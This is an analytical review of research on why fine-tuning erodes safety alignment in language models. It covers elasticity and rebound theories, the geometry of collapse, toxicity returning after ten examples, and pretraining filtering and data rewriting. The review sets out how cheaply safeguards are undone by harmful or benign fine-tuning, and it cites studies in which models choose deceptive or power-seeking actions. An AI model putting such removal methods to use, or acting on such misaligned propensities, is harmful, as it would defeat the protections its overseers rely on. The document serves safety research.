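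Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a compressor whose limited capacity is shared among its pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$, its much smaller alignment data $\mathcal{D}_2$ and a little new data $\mathcal{D}_3$. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so favoring the largest one improves overall compression most. They prove that as $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, compression worsens on both older datasets, but roughly $|\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ times as fast on the alignment data, or about 10,000 times as fast if the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large.

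They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big).$$

Here dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the divergence between the model and the dataset corresponds to stretch.

The proof assumes that the model compresses all the data at once, but real training is sequential, and the order matters. A single refusal added after harmful fine-tuning can restore a model's safeguards. If only dataset size mattered, the ten new examples should have the least influence, since they are by far the smallest dataset. The theorem predicts that the model loses its alignment first and that its fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, which is not quite the same as going back to where it started.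 Ji and colleagues acknowledge that another assumption, about how probability is distributed within each dataset, still needs empirical study.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues looked for two signs of elasticity. One is "resistance", which means that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained state than back towards it. To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Moving back towards the pretrained state gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The difference ranged from 30% (0.2268 compared with 0.3229) to almost nothing (0.1719 compared with 0.1721).

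The results are impressively consistent, but the two directions use different texts, so the lower loss could come from more predictable answers by the earlier copies rather than from less resistance. Comparing how much the loss falls, or training an unrelated model on both sets of answers, would help separate these explanations.

"Rebound" means that the more a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to its earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples scored best at first, but their scores then fell fastest and dropped below those of models trained on fewer, before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of a small model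 pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

Having further to fall would explain why the best models declined fastest, but not why they ended up worse than the others. A pull towards a shared starting point wouldn't explain that either, because it should make the models more alike. The smallest negative dataset had 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show what ten would do.

### A rebound without a pull towards pretraining

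Later work confirms that models rebound, but gives a different reason. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how gradient descent changes the probability $S$ that a model's output is aligned. They too split the model into a mixture, with $q_+$ as the distribution of aligned outputs and $q_-$ as that of the rest. In the simplest case, with one-token outputs and no generalisation between tokens, a small step on data with distribution $p$ at learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-odds of $S$ by about

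$$\eta\Big[(q_+-q_-)\cdot p \;-\; S\,\lVert q_+\rVert^2 \;+\; (1-S)\,\lVert q_-\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term measures whether the new data looks more like aligned or non-aligned output. Huang and colleagues call the other two the rebound force. They arise because raising the probability of the new data must lower the probability of the outputs the model currently makes most likely. This force works against alignment in a well-aligned model, where $S$ is near 1, and for alignment in a badly misaligned one. The pretraining data doesn't appear in this expression, so a model could rebound without any special tendency to return to that data. Changes in log-odds still add up from step to step, as in the Bayesian version, but their size now depends on the learning rate and the model's current state.

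The experiments fit the idea that fine-tuning can quickly reverse a model's behavior in either direction. Models that Huang and colleagues trained on bad advice lost most of their misalignment within a few steps of training on good advice, just as safe models quickly became unsafe. The reversal was rapid regardless of how long the first stage of training lasted, which qualifies the claim that deeper alignment rebounds faster.

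The formula also predicts that narrow training is fragile. The term $\lVert q_+\rVert^2$ is 1 if a model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. To test this prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models on one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers, or safe answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on narrower sets lost safety faster, both with harmful data and with Alpaca. Developers who rely on one stock refusal may make alignment easier to undo.

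The same study found that a model can keep traces of earlier training even after its behaviour returns to where it started. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 base model on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at its original level. The model still gave the safe answers a higher probability than the original model did, typically about 35% per token after the longest safe training, compared with 25% for the original. Models with longer safe training also relearned safety faster. Some of this trace may be the writing style of the model that produced the safe answers. Even so, elasticity alone doesn't explain the trace, since two models with the same safety score differed according to their training history.

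Huang and colleagues describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory, because nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model. The theory also covers only ordinary fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it does not apply to pretraining. So it isn't evidence that a style learned in pretraining leaves the same kind of trace, although that seems likely.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied how individual training examples contribute to reversion. They chose three sets of 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset: those that would change an aligned model most, those that would change it moderately, and a random sample. Training Llama 3.1 raised the success rate of attacks from 3.2% to 15.1% with the high-change examples, 4.9% with the moderate ones and 9.8% with the random ones. The high-change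 examples also left the model closest to the pretrained model, at a divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68 for the moderate examples.

Elasticity predicts this, but the examples with the largest effect were mostly short answers to classification and factual questions. A model that learns to answer tersely may resemble the pretrained model in that respect without being pulled towards it. Even the most damaged Llama was much closer to the aligned model (0.14) than to the pretrained one. The researchers found that the influential examples had only a modest tendency to push the weights towards their pretrained values in the last layer, and none in the middle layers.

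Elasticity is therefore better supported as a description than as an explanation. Small alignment datasets produce fragile behaviour, and reversal is often fast at first. But there is little evidence of a specific pull towards the pretrained distribution, and such a pull would not explain why some models became more toxic than their base versions.

### Drifting into a few sensitive directions

Geometry makes it puzzling that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. If safety depends on only a few directions in the space of a model's weights, unrelated training should almost always leave the weights nearly unchanged along those directions. In a model with 3 billion weights, on average only one three-millionth of a random change's squared length lies within any given set of 1,000 directions.

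In February 2026, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed an answer with three conditions:

- Safety is sharply sensitive to a few directions and almost insensitive to the rest. The low-rank refusal pathway that Guo and colleagues found is an example.
- The new task's first updates are nearly at right angles to those directions, so training looks safe.
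- The loss surface of the new task is curved in such a way that later updates turn towards the sensitive directions.

If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model's weights $\theta^*$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g + \dots$$

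The second condition means that $t\,g$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The third means that $Hg$ does have one, so movement in those directions grows with $t^2$. The aligned model is at a minimum of safety loss in those directions, so the loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16, so safety would appear to change little for a long time and then fail suddenly.

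This result applies to harmless data. Training on toxic examples presumably reduces politeness from the first step, and in that case Springer and colleagues' framework gives a simpler law, in which damage grows with $t^2$. The curvature argument might therefore help explain why training on Dolly raises toxicity, but it isn't needed to explain why ten toxic examples work.

The theory also makes the strong assumption that the aligned model is already optimal for the safety skill in question, so any change can only leave safety the same or make it worse. Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would suffice. They call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold, but they did not measure the third because calculating the curvature of a large model would have taken too much compute.

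The researchers' measurements partly support the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had a judge rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The Alpaca examples in the table were chosen by a method that searches harmless data for the subsets most likely to damage safety.

| Training data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, full fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, LoRA | Llama 3.2, full fine-tuning |
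|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems seriously damaged Qwen3 but did no damage to Llama 3.2 with LoRA, so damage is not inevitable for every model and method. The theory is consistent with this result because its third condition may not hold for Llama, but confirming that would require a measurement.

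Springer and colleagues also calculated how much each set of weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, more overlap generally went with more harm. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because they caused great harm but their overlap was hard to distinguish from that of the safer datasets. With LoRA, overlap and harm were not clearly related. The researchers suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, or that it makes the unmeasured curvature more important.

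The geometry explains at most how a model loses its politeness. Leaving the safe region could just as well produce gibberish or bland text that ignores the request, so the model's ability to write fluent abuse must have another source.

### What ten examples can teach

According to the information argument, a few short examples contain too little information to teach a model toxic style from scratch. Suppose ten toxic examples have 20 tokens each. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 15.6 bits, and all ten examples contain at most about 3,100 bits, or 390 bytes. Marking 1,000 entries in that vocabulary as offensive would take about 7,000 bits, without specifying whom each word insults, how to build a threat or when sarcasm hurts. If a model uses a wide range of offensive language after fine-tuning on the ten examples, most of it must already have been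 in the weights.

Ten examples can easily *select* a style the model already has, though, because they don't have to describe it. Picking one possibility out of 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits, which is the log-odds of 9.2 from the mixture calculation converted from natural logarithms to bits.

The argument is stronger when the training data is harmless, because Qwen3 can't have learned how to answer harmful requests from 100 maths problems. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained couldn't have learned anything about do-it-yourself repairs from unsafe medical advice either.

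Researchers still need to check whether the toxic wording that returns is more varied than the wording in the fine-tuning examples. The average toxicity scores from the relearning test on detoxified models don't measure this variety. A model that had only learned to repeat a few insults from its ten examples could also score highly. Researchers could settle this by counting the slurs, threats and obscenities in the output that appear neither in the examples nor in close variants of them.

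If the range is as wide as it seems, the argument shows that the model still knows the vocabulary and grammar of abuse after alignment. A polite model needs the same knowledge to recognise insults, so the argument doesn't show that a *tendency* to abuse also survived. Ten examples might teach such a model to use this knowledge in a new way, much as a few sentences of instruction can get a polite person to play a bully on stage.

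The argument applies equally to refusal, which a single example restored, so it can't show which behaviour is more fundamental. It also can't distinguish suppression from weakening. In the mixture formula, reducing the toxic weight from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion raises the number of examples needed at $d = 1$ from 9 to only 28. A weight of zero is the exception, but no ordinary language model gives any text a probability of exactly zero. In practice, removal would have to mean that the model has no coherent toxic component to select, so fine-tuning would need to build one. The number of examples needed would depend on how much of that component the model can assemble from its other knowledge of language and people, and none of these theories predicts that number.

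## Models pretrained with and without toxic text

Toxic style may return quickly in fine-tuning because the aligned model had kept it, or because any model could learn it quickly from the same examples. To conclude that the model had kept it, researchers would need to show that a control model pretrained on text without abuse learns the style more slowly from those examples. As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how quickly such a control learns it.

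### The missing comparison

The experiment needs two models of the same design, pretrained on the same amount of text, with abuse in only one of the datasets. Researchers align both in the same way until their toxicity scores are equally low. They then fine-tune each on the same toxic examples with the same settings, and count how many examples it needs to reach a given score. If the model pretrained on abuse needed 10 examples and the control needed 500, something that helps the model relearn toxic style must have survived alignment. The quick return would be almost no evidence of this if the control needed only 12.

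The test should look for kinds of abuse that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. After fine-tuning on ten insults about intelligence, both models will probably insult people's intelligence. Only one of them was pretrained on large numbers of threats and slurs, so a difference between the models should be clearest in those kinds of abuse.

This comparison can show that a model kept something, but it can't prove removal. In *DETER* (2026), models whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining needed substantially more fine-tuning to acquire that knowledge than models pretrained on data with the medical text filtered out. A model can therefore be slow to learn something even if it has seen it before.

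### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came closest to building the right pair of models. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on filtered web text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost completely toxic. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained on each mixture twice with different random seeds. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the amount of clean text.

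The researchers then tried to make each model less toxic. They prompted it to write respectfully and, separately, used steering, which pushes a model's internal states away from toxicity as it generates text. They steered the 30 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) where a probe could best detect toxicity. They also tried instruction tuning and DPO with general-purpose datasets.

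The table compares models pretrained with no 4chan text and models pretrained with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores come from Perspective and are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of texts about 13 demographic groups, and the web prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The last two columns give the next-token loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

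| Treatment | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Web prompts: no 4chan | Web prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
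| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was, as expected, more toxic before treatment than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after every treatment. The reductions differed most for DPO on the web prompts, where toxicity fell by 33 points in the 4chan model and by less than two in the C4 model.

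Strong steering gave the 4chan model its lowest scores, but it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the C4 model, because their losses are almost the same, at 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model still did far better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 compared with 19.8, but slightly worse on the web prompts, at 14.3 compared with 13.3. The DPO result doesn't have this problem, since the two losses are nearly equal.

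### Why more exposure made suppression easier

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for some innocent subject, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs what it writes on that subject.

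The researchers tested this on tiny transformers that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. With so few dimensions, at least one pair of directions must overlap by 0.43 or more, and in practice the average entanglement was about 0.8. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was higher than average, and it fell sharply towards that level as the researchers added examples.

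The evidence for Olmo is less direct because it comes from how accurately probes detect toxicity, not from measurements of entanglement. Probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model pretrained with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. This gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more attention heads on which probes were very accurate, and steering acts on those heads.

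With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions, but it stayed lower than in the model trained only on C4. DPO followed a similar pattern, with web-prompt scores rising from 13.0 at 10% to 16.0 at 20%. Perhaps a stronger tendency to produce abuse eventually outweighs the advantage of a clearer concept of toxicity, but Li and colleagues leave the question open.

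Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models on toxic text, so it is unclear whether the suppression would last. If a clear toxicity direction makes it easy to push a model away from abuse, it may make it just as easy to push the model back, and the 4chan models could relearn abuse fastest. Fine-tuning the DPO versions of these two models on the same ten toxic examples would provide most of the missing comparison.

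Even then, the model trained only on C4 would be an imperfect control. It scored 31.2 on the web prompts although its training data included no 4chan text. C4 contains some abuse, and many of the prompts are hostile, so a model can produce a toxic continuation by staying on the subject. About six of the 50 words closest to the C4-only model's toxicity direction were still toxic, compared with 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

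### Deleting harmful text or rewriting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to build safety into a model from the start. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then instruction-tuned each model on data that included safety examples, after which all the models answered few harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered after the mathematics fine-tuning.

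| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scoring 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful text made the final model slightly less safe than leaving it in. The safety gains came from rewriting the text. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues where an assistant politely refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics. The share fell to 8.4% when they tagged unsafe text during pretraining and used a search that avoided continuations likely to lead to such a tag.

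Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. This may be right, but a rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak support. The added data contained many refusals, so training on those could also explain the later improvements.

The same group returned to the question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They introduced the rewritten material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% gave the best results. Adding more of the material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that practice is not the whole explanation. But the study had no model pretrained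 on unfiltered text, so it is stronger evidence for adding the rewritten material than for the claim that filtering does harm.

Both studies measured compliance, so neither shows how often a model writes insults. But their results suggest that harmful material learned in pretraining is not the only reason alignment fails, because the model with the cleanest pretraining kept its safeguards worst.

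### Filtering works better for biology

Filtering has been much more successful at keeping knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version of a biology test and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

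The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text like what the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breakers, one of the methods in the relearning test on toxic wording.

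This comparison has been made for biology but not for toxic style. A model pretrained without the biology material learned it slowly, while a model pretrained with it and then put through circuit breaking regained it quickly. The second model must have kept much of what it had learned. REPO is meant to make a model pretrained on abusive text more like one that never saw such text.

The resistance is large only in relative terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. The paper's own experiments used protein models pretrained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model.

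O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to fine-tuning a model on dangerous biology would be getting the text, because assembling good data takes expensive expert work. But anyone can collect thousands of insults in an afternoon, so a filter that raised the number of examples needed from ten to 10,000 would hardly slow down someone who wanted an abusive model. Researchers could still learn a great deal from that increase about what remains in a model after alignment.

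### Is toxic style a propensity or a kind of knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with filtering biology text fits poorly with the results for toxic and harmful text. They suggest that filtering keeps a model from acquiring precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but doesn't prevent propensities such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests. A model can show these propensities without any specific knowledge.

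To test this, they took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers and scored them on 250 other requests. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were considerably more vulnerable to a prompt that contained several examples of harmful answers.

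The result fits the conjecture but is poor evidence about toxic wording, because the judge scored compliance. Instruction tuning teaches every chat model to answer requests, and removing harmful text from pretraining can't remove that habit. A filtered model therefore only has to extend it to a few more subjects.

The two models may also have been too similar for filtering to make much difference. Even the unfiltered one was trained on educational web pages, programming questions and mathematics, which contain much less abuse than the open web. Li and colleagues' models, whose training data was up to a quarter 4chan, would give a far stronger contrast.

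Besides what the filter removed, the biology and compliance experiments also differed in model size, training data, and the amount of text used in the attacks. A fair test of the conjecture would filter abuse and biology out of the same corpus and measure how fast the resulting models learn each.

Toxic style probably belongs partly in both categories. Slurs, coded insults and the stereotypes behind them are specific facts about language and society that a model couldn't guess without having read them. But a threat or a sneer can consist entirely of words that appeared in the novels, news reports and polite advice in a model's training data. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filtered model should learn to threaten people about as quickly as an unfiltered one, but should use few slurs beyond those in its fine-tuning examples. The information argument leads to the same prediction, because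 ten short texts can't supply a vocabulary of slurs.

Something similar seems to happen in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. In the two largest models, filtering out viral proteins hurt predictions of a mutation's effect on viral fitness more than predictions of its effect on protein stability. The researchers think knowledge of other proteins may carry over better to some predictions than to others. Filtering is least effective when a model can infer the missing information from the remaining data.

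Filters also miss some toxic text, and a model can learn from even a small amount. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from snippets in a few of its English training documents. A model trained on otherwise clean text could similarly learn abusive language from a phrase quoted in a news story.

### A closer control for a propensity

The closest thing to a controlled test of a propensity in 2026 is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which concerns how models behave as AI assistants. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI, much of which describes AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They then asked the base models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. A model trained on the unfiltered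 text plus about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

Pretraining text can therefore affect how a model tends to behave, and adding good examples worked better than deleting bad ones. After identical alignment training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text. The differences also persisted through further training on harmless data.

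But the researchers report that this change to the pretraining text did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The conjecture predicts this result for a propensity that a model can rebuild from other material. Their filter removed text about AI but kept text about human cruelty, so a model could still have learned to play a villain from novels and crime reports.

One of their results closely resembles the 4chan experiment. The base model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was the most misaligned, yet after alignment it was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that more exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. The pattern now appears in two quite different propensities, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

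### What filtered models can still recognise

A model pretrained on clean text might be hard to align if it needs to have read abuse to recognise it. For medical knowledge, this worry proved mostly unfounded. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used a classifier to find individual medical tokens in the pretraining text. Training either kept these tokens in the input without teaching the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

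The placeholder method worked best. The largest model trained this way did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the placeholder model needed fine-tuning on 13 times as many tokens of medical text as a model treated with RMU after pretraining. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Maini and colleagues removed whole documents of harmful text, so their results may understate what a more precise filter could do.

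Models with so little medical knowledge still represented whether a text was medical. Linear probes separated medical from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

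The likely explanation is that a filtered model only has to detect that its input is unfamiliar. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. They could detect that the input was unfamiliar but could not identify its subject.

The researchers point out that toxicity offers no such shortcut. Polite text contains most of the words that abusive people use, though not in abusive sentences, so those words aren't unfamiliar to a model pretrained on it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models with less toxic training data were worse at identifying toxic text. It may also explain why DPO barely changed the model pretrained without 4chan data.

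In the missing comparison, both models should start the relearning test with the same toxicity score, but on the web prompts DPO left the C4 model, the control, at 29.7 and the 4chan model at 13.0. Because the control would start with a higher score, it might reach the target after fewer examples even if it learned abuse more slowly. Researchers could avoid this by stopping the 4chan model's alignment early, when its score matches the control's.

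A third model would help separate knowledge of abuse from a tendency to produce it. It could be pretrained on text rewritten in a similar way to Maini and colleagues' data, so that the text explains and condemns insults, threats and slurs but is never in the voice of someone using them. If ten toxic examples made this model abusive as quickly as they made an aligned model pretrained on raw abuse, knowledge of abuse would be enough to explain the quick return of toxic style. If the third model took much longer to become abusive, the aligned model must have kept something more than knowledge.
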